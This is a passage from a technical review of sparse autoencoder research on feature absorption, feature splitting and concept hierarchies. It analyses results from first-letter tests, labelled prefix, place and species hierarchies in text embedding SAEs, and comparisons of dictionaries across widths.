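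Absorption also differs between TopK and ReLU SAEs. Averaged over letters, it reached 22–32% in the widest TopK SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 40, but never exceeded 7.8% in a ReLU SAE. SAEBench nevertheless ranks ReLU SAEs last on absorption, possibly because it defines absorption differently. At an L0 below about 50, the ReLU SAEs had no proper letter latent, and the latents chosen for a letter activated on only 9–70% of its words. In most of the missed words, no single latent represented the letter instead, so full absorption was low. SAEBench's absorption score would still be high, because it attributes whatever the weak letter latent doesn't supply to the other latents.

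The TopK results also show why a letter latent can fail to activate. At k = 20, on words where only a narrower latent activated, the letter latent's value before the TopK step was positive 85–96% of the time, compared with 2–12% for a random latent. The encoder had detected the letter, but at least 20 other latents had larger values. For k of 80 or more, the letter latent typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th on such words, so allowing a few more active latents after training wouldn't make it activate.

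### Are the absorbing latents really children?

Every form of "short" starts with S, so the "short" latent fits the theory neatly, but many other absorbing latents don't. In the SAE with 4k latents and an L0 of 40, one latent absorbed 306 of the 682 test words that the S latent missed. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a word, as in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with S. Across all the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated an absorbing latent didn't start with the absorbed letter. Many of these latents respond to a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor".

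The letter latents are also broader than their labels. They respond to something like "this letter near the start", so the latent for B also activates on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues found that only 5% of the letter latents they examined matched their letter closely. They conclude that absorption happens when two of the model's own concepts overlap and the SAE uses the more specific one.

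One of their arguments for this is weak. They report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents activates mainly on tokens that activate the letter latent, but absorption makes this almost inevitable, because an absorbing latent activates on words where the letter latent fails to. Activations on tokens that don't start with the letter are much better evidence. If half of a latent's tokens don't start with S, the strict hierarchy in the absorption proof doesn't hold for it, and adding the S direction on those tokens creates an error that other latents have to correct. A sparse SAE can still gain from combining features that often occur together, as the toy experiments with too low an L0 showed. Part of the measured absorption may therefore come from correlation and a tight limit on active latents, rather than from hierarchy itself.

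Absorption does not explain every word that a letter latent misses. The B latent often misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", but of 84 such verbs that the probe classified correctly, another latent had absorbed only one. The model seems to represent the first letter of these words weakly, so there is little for any latent to detect. Across all 36 SAEs, absorption accounted for 19% of the words that the letter latents missed. In the sparser TopK SAEs with at least 16k latents, it accounted for 50–71%, spread over many latents. At 65k latents and an L0 of 40, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing latents, each responsible for around 1% of the misses.

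### From spelling to meaning

Karvonen and colleagues give "pig implies mammal" and "India implies Asia" as examples of where absorption should occur, but their test covers only letters. Spelling differs from such categories in ways that could matter. Thousands of words start with a given letter, while a continent has a few dozen countries. The first letter of a word rarely helps a model continue ordinary text, but the model may constantly use the fact that a pig is an animal, and so represent it more strongly. The first-letter test also uses single words in an artificial prompt.

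Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the test to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colors, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They used natural occurrences of these words in a large text collection. The results below are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations, for BatchTopK SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small.

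| Test | Mean absorption score | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| First letters | 25.3% ± 2.3 | 21.4% ± 2.1 |
| Concept families | 55.2% ± 1.4 | 29.6% ± 8.7 |

The mean absorption score is about twice as high for meanings as for letters. The difference in full absorption is small compared with the variation between runs, so latents for whole families may be inactive no more often than letter latents are. More often, they stay active but supply only part of the family's direction. Scores can also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the mean score for concept families in TopK SAEs.

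Some of the higher score may not reflect absorption in the usual sense. Weekdays and months form loops, which SAEs tend to cover with many overlapping latents. Each of those latents contains part of the family's direction, which the metric counts as absorption even if the SAE never had a clean "weekday" latent that stopped firing on some weekdays. Results for countries and animals alone would be more useful for judging hierarchies, because those families have no obvious circular order.

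Zhang and colleagues also tried word lists that fall into broader groups, such as weekdays within "time". In 60% of cases, the latent for the narrow list activated mostly where the group's latent did not, compared with 13% when they replaced the list with random words from the same group. This mainly shows that narrow latents also respond to things outside the category, as the "st" latent does. It is weak evidence of absorption, because their method chooses a group latent that is active on at least 70% of the group's words, which excludes latents with large gaps.

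These tests make it likely that absorption affects meanings as well as spelling, but they don't reliably measure how often it occurs in a strict hierarchy, such as species within kingdoms or cities within countries. Peng and colleagues label hierarchies of both kinds, along with two-letter prefixes, and measure directly whether a single latent in text embedding models detects each level.

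## Tests against labelled word prefixes, places and species

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine widths, doubling from 512 to 131,072 latents. At each width, they tested whether single latents could pick out first letters, continents and biological kingdoms, as well as the narrower categories within them. On average, broad categories scored best in the widest SAEs, the opposite of what one would expect from the first-letter tests.

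### The dictionaries

The SAEs are TopK SAEs for two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 numbers per text) and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 numbers). The training set's approximately 90 million texts come from 13 collections and are mostly questions, answers and reference passages. Many are not in English.

The number of active latents, k, grows with the dictionary. It is 32 for the four narrowest SAEs, 64 for the next three and 128 for the two widest. All the SAEs except the widest Gemini one trained on about 2 billion samples, or some 23 passes through the data. Too many latents in that SAE never activated, so the researchers strengthened the loss term that revives such latents and doubled the training time. Differences in results between the narrowest and widest SAEs could therefore come from width, k or, for Gemini, the changes in training.

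### Three hierarchies

| Hierarchy | Texts | Categories at each level |
|---|---|---|
| Word prefixes | The 200,000 most frequent English words, one word per text | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Places | 69,182 cities, each in two questions | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Species | 382,781 scientific and common names of 123,495 species | 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families, 43 genera |

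Every category has at least 100 words, cities or species. There are fewer genera than families because few genera contain 100 species with an English name.

The species test mixes spelling with meaning. A scientific name begins with the genus, so a latent for *Quercus* could activate on *Quercus alba* from the spelling alone. But about two thirds of the texts are common names, which often don't include the genus.

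The researchers embedded "what country is [city] in" to test for countries and "what continent is [city] in" to test for continents, rather than city names alone. Without a question of this kind, no SAE of any width could reliably detect the continent. The embedding of a bare city name may hardly represent the continent, or the information may be there and the SAEs failed to isolate it. A linear probe trained on the bare names would show which explanation is right.

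The continent result shows only that a latent can pick out African cities when the text prompts for a continent. The latent probably isn't a reliable way to find every text about an African city, since most of those texts don't prompt for a continent. The continent and country scores also come from different texts, so they don't show that both latents activate on the same text, as a parent and child should.

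### Choosing and grading a latent

The researchers split each list in half, dividing the words evenly within each two-letter prefix and the cities evenly within each country. For each category, such as "starts with a", they took every latent that activated on the first half and tried each observed activation value as a threshold. They kept the single latent and threshold with the highest F1 on that half. The category's score is the F1 of that latent and threshold on the second half.

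A dictionary of 131,072 latents has 256 times as many candidates as one of 512. Some will fit the first half by chance but fit the second half less well, so this overfitting should if anything lower a wide SAE's final score. However, a wide SAE is also more likely to have a latent that overlaps with a category for some unrelated reason, and the split doesn't remove this advantage because the overlap would be just as real in the second half. Running the same search on random dictionaries of each width would show how large the advantage is. It should be small for a first letter with thousands of words, and larger for a category with only 50 members in each half.

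The scores also don't measure how latents behave on texts outside the lists. A latent for plants is scored on whether it separates plant names from the names of animals and fungi, so its precision here would not fall if it also activated on recipes or football reports.

### Results by level

At all ten levels, mean F1 peaks at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. These means give every category equal weight and pool the two embedding models. Scores generally rise with width, though unevenly, both for parents such as first letters, continents and kingdoms and for children such as prefixes, countries and genera. If wider SAEs generally lost their broad latents, the parents' scores should have fallen as the children's rose.

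Peng and colleagues also counted parent-child pairs, because high mean scores for parents and for children could come from different families. A pair passes if the parent and the child each have an F1 above 0.6 and their best latents are different. There are 216 pairs of a letter and a two-letter prefix, 87 pairs of a continent and a country, and 453 pairs at adjacent ranks in the species hierarchy. The number of passing pairs grows with width in all three hierarchies.

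A latent can reach an F1 of 0.6 despite large gaps, since one that never activates wrongly needs a recall of only 43%. The animal latent in the earlier made-up example missed every dog and every cat, yet its F1 of 0.65 would have passed. The pair counts therefore show that wide SAEs have recognizable latents at both levels, but not how completely the parent latents cover their concepts.

If a category covers more than 43% of a list, a latent that activates on the entire list also gets an F1 above 0.6. With only four kingdoms, at least one may well be that large, and its latent might do little more than detect species names. This can't explain the results for two-letter prefixes, because each covers a small share of the words.

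### The letter "a"

The researchers report recall for the prefix "a" separately for four groups of 70, 339, 292 and 456 words, which shows where the gaps in recall are. The table gives recall in SAEs for the Gemini model, measured as the share of held-out words in each group on which a latent activates.

| SAE | Latent | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
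| 512 latents, k = 32 | Best for "a" | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 latents, k = 32 | Best for "a" | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 latents, k = 32 | Best for the group | None above 0.5 except the "a" latent | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 131,072 latents, k = 128 | Best for "a" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 131,072 latents, k = 128 | Best for the group | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Across the four groups combined, the "a" latent activates on 96% of the words at a width of 512, 37% at 2,048 and 96% at 131,072.

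The middle rows look like absorption. At a width of 2,048, the groups "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, and the "a" latent misses most of their words. "Ah" has no good latent of its own, and the "a" latent still covers all its words. A latent for "a" therefore still exists but misses words that its child latents cover, although Peng and colleagues describe the "a" feature as having seemed to disappear.

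The decoder directions fit this interpretation. The researchers expressed the narrower SAEs' directions as weighted sums of the best prefix directions from the widest SAE. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab" latent's direction is roughly 0.85 times the widest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction, and the latents for "ap" and "as" are similar mixtures. The "a" latent has a weight of 0.92 on the widest SAE's "a" direction and only 0.10 on "ah". As in the toy models, the parent latent's direction is nearly right even though the latent misses most of the words.

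This calculation takes the widest SAE's directions as the standard, so they come out pure by construction. The similarity between directions within each SAE is better evidence. Among the best latents for "a" and its two-letter prefixes, the median cosine similarity is 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. Two otherwise perpendicular directions would have a cosine of 0.144 if each contained 0.38 of the "a" direction. The two-letter prefix directions may therefore still have contained about as much of the "a" direction at 32,768 latents as at 2,048, and lost it only in the last two doublings, during which k also doubled. Even in the widest SAE, the same latent is the best detector for both "ac" and "ak", perhaps because they often sound alike.

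Some other letters show the same fall and return, among the 25 with enough two-letter prefixes to test. "X" is the letter left out.

### Do parent and child activate together?

In a complete two-level code, an "ab" word should activate both the "ab" latent and the "a" latent. F1 doesn't test this, because it grades each latent separately. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, propose measuring it directly, as the share of the child's activations on which the parent is active too:

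activation implication = P(parent latent on | child latent on)

The recalls for "a" limit how often the parent latent can be on when the child latent is on. In the widest SAE, the "ab" latent is on for 75% of "ab" words and the "a" latent is off for 5%. Even if the "ab" latent were on for all of that 5%, the "a" latent would accompany it at least 93% of the time. The corresponding minimum is 91% for "ap", 97% for "as" and 100% for "ah", so for this letter the widest SAE uses separate latents for the two levels on the same words. At a width of 2,048, the "a" latent is on for 24% of "ab" words and the "ab" latent for 87%, so the parent can accompany the child at most 27% of the time.

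Peng and colleagues also looked for hierarchies in the widest Gemini SAE without using labels. They counted one latent as the parent of another if the parent was active on at least about 70% of the child's texts and the child was active on no more than half of the parent's texts. They also excluded rare latents and pairs that could overlap just because the parent is common. After they dropped links that skipped a level, 114,762 pairs remained. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

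These pairs show that many broad latents activate together with narrower ones in a very wide SAE. They can't show how often a broad latent fails to activate on part of its category, because the search discards any pair in which the parent misses much more than 30% of the child's texts. If a "food" latent never activated on texts about cheese, the list would omit that pair. The actual food hierarchy includes cheese, with cheddar and mozzarella below it.

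A parent can also weaken, without switching off, as its child's activation grows. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. They look for it by correlating the parent's activation with that of its most active child, over inputs where at least one child is active. They found that both soft absorption and the usual kind, in which the parent is off, systematically damaged the hierarchies in SAEs trained on images. The prefix test would detect soft absorption only when the parent's activation fell below the chosen threshold.

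### What happens when k stays at 128

The "a" latent's F1 recovered between widths of 2,048 and 131,072, but k also rose from 32 to 128 over that range. To separate the effects of width and k, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents at k = 128 and compared them with the two widest SAEs, which already used that k. With k fixed, the dip in F1 disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

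Width still matters when k is low. At k = 32, recall on "ab" words fell from 0.96 with 512 latents to 0.24 with 2,048. Because few latents could be active at once, the SAE used the extra width to replace "a" and "ab" with one mixed latent. Mixing them was apparently less useful at k = 128.

This result supports the atomic theory's prediction that a very wide SAE can keep parents along with their children. But it weakens the more surprising prediction that extra width brings back a parent lost at an intermediate width. In the one series where the parent disappeared and came back, k increased as well as width. In the series with constant k, the parent never disappeared. The explanation in terms of one, two or three latents per family suggests that there should be a dip at some intermediate width even with a large k.

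The control does not rule out that dip. It includes no SAEs with 1,024, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 latents, so it leaves out the width where recall on "ab" words was 0.24 and would miss a loss of the parent that occurs only near 2,048 latents.

With k fixed at 128, the share of latents that can be active on each text also depends on the SAE's width. It is up to a quarter in the SAE with 512 latents, compared with 0.1% in the widest. The test texts are also single words, which probably contain far fewer features than a paragraph does. An SAE that can use 128 latents for the word "abandon" can represent its first letter, its first two letters and much else. A long passage has many more features to represent with the same 128 latents, so a parent latent that is complete on isolated words might still be inactive there.

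### Why the first-letter tests point the other way

In the first-letter tests, absorption grew with dictionary width, and the parent did not return even at a million latents. Much of the conflict with the prefix results comes from how the experiments set k, the number of active latents. The first-letter comparisons hold k roughly constant as the dictionary grows, while Peng and colleagues raise it fourfold.

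The two kinds of experiment agree fairly well where they vary the same thing. In the TopK SAEs that Zhang and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B, extra width greatly increased absorption at a fixed L0, and a higher L0 nearly removed it. Extra width likewise damaged the "a" latent at a low k, and a higher k repaired it. The results differ on F1, however. The higher L0 left the Gemma letter latent with a lower F1 than in the small SAE, while in the embedding SAEs mean F1 was highest in the widest dictionaries.

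Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to solve absorption. The prefix results don't contradict this, since even the widest SAE's "a" latent misses 5% of "ab" words and 7% of "ap" words. Some of those misses may be absorption, and others may have different causes, such as a weakly represented first letter. F1 can also improve while absorption gets worse, because a gain in precision can outweigh a loss of recall. A latent with perfect precision that misses a tenth of its category still has an F1 of 0.95.

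The SAEs also describe different objects. In the Gemma tests, each activation vector belongs to one token and has to help the model predict what comes next, so the identity of the word is likely to dominate it. An embedding summarizes a whole text. It's not obvious why summarizing a whole text should protect broad features, and *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports the same kind of feature splitting in embedding SAEs that others had seen in language models. But the good results apply only to embeddings until someone runs the prefix test on a language model's inner layers, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

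In the first-letter tests, the absorbing latents often belong to single words such as "short", while the prefix test looks only at latents for two-letter groups. But if a word latent absorbed the first letter in an embedding SAE, the "a" latent would miss that word and its recall would fall. High recall is therefore evidence against any absorption that switches the parent off, whichever latent is responsible, at least on the words tested.

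### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The grid lacks wide SAEs with a low k. If k stayed at 32 up to 131,072 latents and the "a" latent still regained its recall on "ab" words, extra width would be enough to restore a parent latent. If recall stayed low, the recovery in the original series must have come from the higher k. The grid also needs SAEs with 1,024 and 2,048 latents at k = 128, to check for a brief dip that the existing control could have missed. All of these SAEs should get the same amount of training, with several random starts for each.

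Training the same grid of SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B would test whether the results are specific to embeddings. Researchers could measure each SAE's recall for each two-letter group and its absorption for first letters. A linear probe would show which words the model represents well enough for a miss to count against the SAE. If parent features stayed complete in the embedding SAEs but developed gaps in the Gemma SAEs at every k that kept precision high, the type of activation would be the likely cause.

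The results of both experiments should include activation implication and the correlation between parent and child strengths, as well as F1. For the places, this requires running the continent and country latents on the same texts. The hardest and most useful test would be a text that mentions the city in an ordinary sentence without asking where it is.

### Fields of mathematics

Descriptions of feature splitting often use mathematics as the example. Chanin and colleagues illustrate it by saying that "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry", but their experiments are about the first letters of words.

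*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) comes closer to a test on academic subjects. It describes TopK SAEs for embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. A language model named each latent after reading the five abstracts that activated it most strongly and some that didn't activate it. To check the name, a second language model received six more abstracts, three of which activated the latent.

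This procedure can show that a latent's name is reasonable, but it is poorly suited to finding examples the latent misses. If a latent for galaxies never activated on dwarf galaxies, the check would reveal this only if one of the three non-activating abstracts happened to be about dwarf galaxies.

The SAEs of Peng and colleagues contain mathematical latents, including one for trigonometric half-angle identities that has a match in the SAEs of both embedding models. Peng and colleagues also describe a latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The widest SAE has separate latents for these meanings. Because the meanings are unrelated, this example doesn't show what happens to a "mathematics" latent when its subcategory "algebra" gets its own latent.

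Authors assign arXiv papers to subject categories such as number theory and algebraic geometry, so the labels for a proper test already exist. Researchers could embed the abstracts, find the best latent for mathematics as a whole, and measure its recall within each field. A latent that covered number theory but missed algebraic geometry would have the same kind of gap as the "a" latent at 2,048. The hierarchy is looser than in spelling, since many papers belong to several fields and a physics paper may be mostly mathematics. The test should therefore include both single-label and mixed papers. It should also include a linear probe to show how well any direction in the embedding could separate mathematics from neighbouring fields.

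## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes without labels

Labelled tests cover only the categories someone has listed, which are a small part of what an SAE learns. Researchers can cover every latent by comparing whole dictionaries with each other, but without labels it is harder to tell whether a broad latent is complete.

### Base64 and San Francisco

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. In their SAE with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that seemed to activate on every token of such strings. In their SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents together covered the same strings. One activated more on letters and another more on digits. The third activated on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing that it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", base64 for six spaces.

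Treating digits separately helps the model predict the next token. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a letter should follow a token made of digits. The narrow latents therefore hold real information, but none of the three represents base64 in general, so this is feature splitting.

In the best-known example from a large model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE split into two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had latents about earthquakes in the same region of the dictionary, where the smallest had nothing similar. Larger SAEs therefore add latents for new subjects as well as splitting existing ones.

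Such cases show that a broad latent can give way to narrower ones, but not how often this happens, because researchers picked them for being striking. They also leave open whether the broad latent is gone. One of the eleven San Francisco latents could be the old one, except that it no longer activates on the Golden Gate Bridge. Ruling this out would require measuring how much text about San Francisco each latent misses. Templeton and colleagues call this sensitivity and report that it was harder to measure than whether a latent's activations fit its description.

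The researchers used lists of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to study which concepts have a latent. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million working latents. Rare concepts often had no latent. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

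This study's lists contained only narrow concepts, so its results don't show whether the frequency rule also holds for broad ones. If frequency were all that mattered, an SAE with a feature for Alcatraz should also have one for San Francisco, which comes up far more often.

### Moving latents from one SAE to another

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a method called stitching to separate new information from finer versions of old latents. They take a latent from a larger SAE and add its contribution to the output of a smaller SAE. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined output now includes it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

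They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. There were too many combinations of latents to test them all, so they classified most latents by cosine similarity, counting a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. On the pair with 768 and 1,536 latents, those below the threshold tended to lower the error and those above it tended to raise it. On two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the best threshold was 0.4, so the right value depends on the model or the SAE.

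By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel. One of them activates on the phrase "make sure", and its closest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. The 1,536-latent SAE has an error 18% lower than the smaller one, so new information accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

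The other half requires swapping. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose cosine similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced each linked group from the smaller SAE with its counterparts from the larger one. A swap almost always lowered the number of active latents, since the larger SAE represents the same information more sparsely. They alternated additions and swaps to turn the SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288 in four stages.

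The number of reconstruction latents in the larger SAE can't show whether a broad feature survived there. Suppose the smaller SAE has a latent that points exactly along the animal direction. A clean dog latent in the larger SAE is at right angles to it, so it counts as novel. A dog latent that has absorbed the animal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the animal latent, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. An animal latent in the larger SAE would also count as a reconstruction latent, whether it fires on all animals or misses some.

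Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. If there are three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. Colour and shape are independent here, so neither is the parent of the other. But the larger SAE has no single latent for "blue", just as feature splitting can leave no single latent for a parent. Three latents contain the blue direction, and none of them activates on everything blue.

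A latent for blue squares belongs under both "blue" and "square", which a tree does not allow. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this pattern when they linked latents across SAEs of different sizes. Latents for technical writing split as the dictionary grew, but some also merged.

### Taking latents apart

If many latents in a large SAE are combinations, a second SAE should be able to separate them into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained such a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs instead of on a model's activations. It has 2,304 meta-latents and uses an average of four to reconstruct each direction.

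Latents often break down into meta-latents that make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To test this on more than a few examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent and asked it to pick the matching latent from five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random, so knowing only that the latent had something to do with science would often be enough. The meta-SAE also explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent's direction may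 include what is particular to Einstein.

The meta-latents had directions close to those of latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the ordinary SAE's and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. A large SAE's directions are therefore partly sums of directions that a small SAE represents separately, as we would expect if narrow latents had absorbed broad ones.

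However, a meta-SAE uses only the latents' directions. It can show that the Einstein latent supplies part of the scientist direction, but not whether a scientist latent fails to activate on texts about Einstein or just activates more weakly than it should. Determining that would require both latents' activations on the same texts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of features that can't be broken down further, and they recommend choosing the width to suit the task. Peng and colleagues would attribute this result to sparsity. The average number of active latents in the GPT-2 SAEs stayed between 35 and 44 while the number of latents grew 128-fold, and tests with synthetic data and with labels both found that too few active latents encourage mixing. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. Training a meta-SAE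 on a very wide dictionary with more active latents would help show whether sparsity is the cause. If that dictionary's latents couldn't be broken down further, four meta-latents should explain much less than 55% of the variance.

### Which latents persist

Peng and colleagues compared their nine SAEs for each embedding model to test the recovery principle's prediction that wider SAEs keep the common features of narrower ones. They measured persistence much as in their simulations. Two latents from different SAEs can be paired if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Each latent can belong to only one pair, and an algorithm finds the largest possible set of pairs.

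At a width of 4,096, 72.6% of the latents for the Gemini embeddings and 69.4% of those for the Nemotron embeddings persisted through all five wider SAEs. At 32,768, only 48.5% and 38.9% persisted, even though there were just two wider SAEs to match. Matching by activation gave similar results at 4,096, with 59.7% and 66.4% of the latents persisting at a correlation of at least 0.7.

A latent can fail to persist for reasons unrelated to width. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and changing the seed changes the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. Peng and colleagues therefore retrained three of their Gemini SAEs with a new seed. Separately, they retrained SAEs of the same three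 widths with k = 128.

| Width and original k | Latents with a match in a same-width SAE with another seed | Persist in all wider SAEs, original seed | Persist, new seed | Persist, k raised to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, k = 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096, k = 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| 32,768, k = 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% | 39.3% |

The share of latents that persist barely depends on which seed is used. However, differences between seeds help explain why so few latents persist at width 32,768. Only 54.5% of them have a match in an SAE of the same width trained with a different seed, so the 48.5% that persist is not far below what one could expect. At width 512, 92% of latents have a match across seeds, but only 59% persist. The narrowest SAE therefore reliably learns many latents that at least one wider SAE lacks. It is also the SAE most likely to have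 latents that blend a broad concept with its subcategories.

The last column is harder to interpret because only the narrower SAE in each comparison had its k changed. The SAE with 512 latents and k = 128 was compared with six wider ones with a k of 32 or 64, so its lower figure may partly reflect the difference in k. Peng and colleagues take the general decline as support for increasing k along with width, but the comparison at 32,768, the only one with the same k throughout, gives mixed results. Raising k to 128 there lowered persistence from 48.5% to 39.3% for Gemini but raised it from 38.9% to 41.5% for Nemotron.

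Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. In the Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time. For Nemotron, the figure was about 90%. The relationship was weaker in the narrowest SAEs.

SAEs of the same width also shared latents when the researchers trained them on different texts, with 26% to 59% of decoder directions matching. At most 15% of directions matched, and usually far fewer, when they instead used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Some of what an SAE learns therefore doesn't depend on the particular training texts.

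### Broad latents and k-means clusters

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with k-means, a standard method that assigns each text to exactly one of a chosen number of clusters. As the number of clusters grows, all the clusters become smaller. But wider SAEs had about as many common latents as narrow ones, along with a longer tail of rare ones.

This is evidence against the idea that a wider SAE simply divides everything into finer pieces. Part of the contrast comes from the methods, though, because a text about a dog can activate both an animal latent and a dog latent but can belong to only one k-means cluster. The researchers counted a latent as present on a text only if its activation exceeded the SAE's median positive activation. By that measure, the average latent can be present on at most 3.1% of texts in the narrowest SAE and 0.05% in the widest. The average k-means cluster shrinks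 faster, from 0.2% of texts to less than 0.001%.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these limits explain some of the pattern, and describe the result as consistent with atomic features rather than proof of them. They avoided one problem by repeating the comparison with k = 128 at five widths. But dictionaries with the same number of common latents may not share the same ones, and a latent can stay common after losing some of its cases.

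### Why a match is not a complete broad latent

Peng and colleagues' own example of pets, cats and dogs shows how little a match may prove. In that example, a broad latent along (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 gives way to two mixtures, (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2. The cosine similarity between the broad latent and the first mixture is

(2 + 1)/(√6 × √2) ≈ 0.87

This is well above 0.7, so the two match. The broad latent also matches the clean pet latent in a still larger SAE (cosine similarity 0.82), so it would count as persistent at every width, including the one at which the parent disappears.

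Matching by activation is only slightly stricter. Suppose one latent activates with constant strength on every text in a rare category, and another does the same on half of those texts. Their correlation is about √0.5, or 0.71. A broad latent could therefore stop activating on nearly half of its category and still be counted as a match.

The researchers also applied a stricter rule that accepts a pair only if neither latent has another possible partner above the threshold. This rule would reject the match at the middle stage of the pet example, because the broad latent resembles both mixtures equally. It would still accept a parent that keeps its direction but loses some of its cases, as the latent for words that start with "a" did in the SAE with 2,048 latents.

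Persistence can also fall when nothing of value is lost, as when a polysemantic latent splits into its separate meanings. The overall percentage also mixes broad and narrow latents, so 70% could still persist if every broad latent disappeared but most narrow ones stayed. To learn about parents, one would have to sort the latents by breadth and then measure what share of the inputs that activated each broad latent also activate its match.

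### Reading a hierarchy from one dictionary

Comparing sizes isn't the only way to look for parents without labels. Peng and colleagues' search for parent-child pairs in their widest Gemini SAE used its activations on all 89.8 million training texts. They counted a latent as active above 0.05, which excludes very weak activations. A parent P and a child C had to meet these conditions:

- C is active on at least 100 texts, P is active on more texts than C, and the two are active together on at least 100.
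- P is active on at least 70% of the texts where C is active.
- C is active on at most 50% of the texts where P is active.
- P is at least five times as common on C's texts as on texts in general.

The 70% applies to a cautious estimate rather than the observed share. If P is active on 90 of C's 100 texts, the estimate is 82.6%. For 900 out of 1,000, it is 88.0%, because chance affects a larger sample less. Requiring P to be more common than C prevents loops, such as two latents that are each other's parent.

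This produced 154,316 pairs. Removing links that skip a level, such as a direct one from "food" to "cheddar" when "cheese" lies in between, left 114,762. A latent can still have several parents, so the result is a network rather than a tree.

The researchers chose the chain from food to potatoes to hash browns, along with the rest of a 33-latent food hierarchy, by looking for branches that made sense. Some of the other branches are less like a taxonomy. The nutritional information branch, for instance, includes latents for boilerplate rather than kinds of food: one for a stock sentence that breaks down a food's calories into fat, carbohydrates and protein, and another for the standard note about a 2,000-calorie diet.

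The figure of 114,762 pairs is hard to judge because nobody has checked what share of them makes sense or used shuffled activations to estimate how many would arise by chance.

*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* looks for larger groups of related latents instead of pairs. Each group, called a "feature family", has a hierarchy inside it. One can picture the method as a table of how often each pair of latents is active together. If the latents are in the right order, most of the nonzero entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and each block is a family.

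Blocks of this kind show that latents with related meanings activate together. But latents for "leash", "dog" and "vet" can also form a block because they share a topic, even though none is a parent of the others. Identifying a parent requires finding a latent that activates in most of the cases where another does, and in many where the other doesn't.

### Pairs that activate together without belonging together

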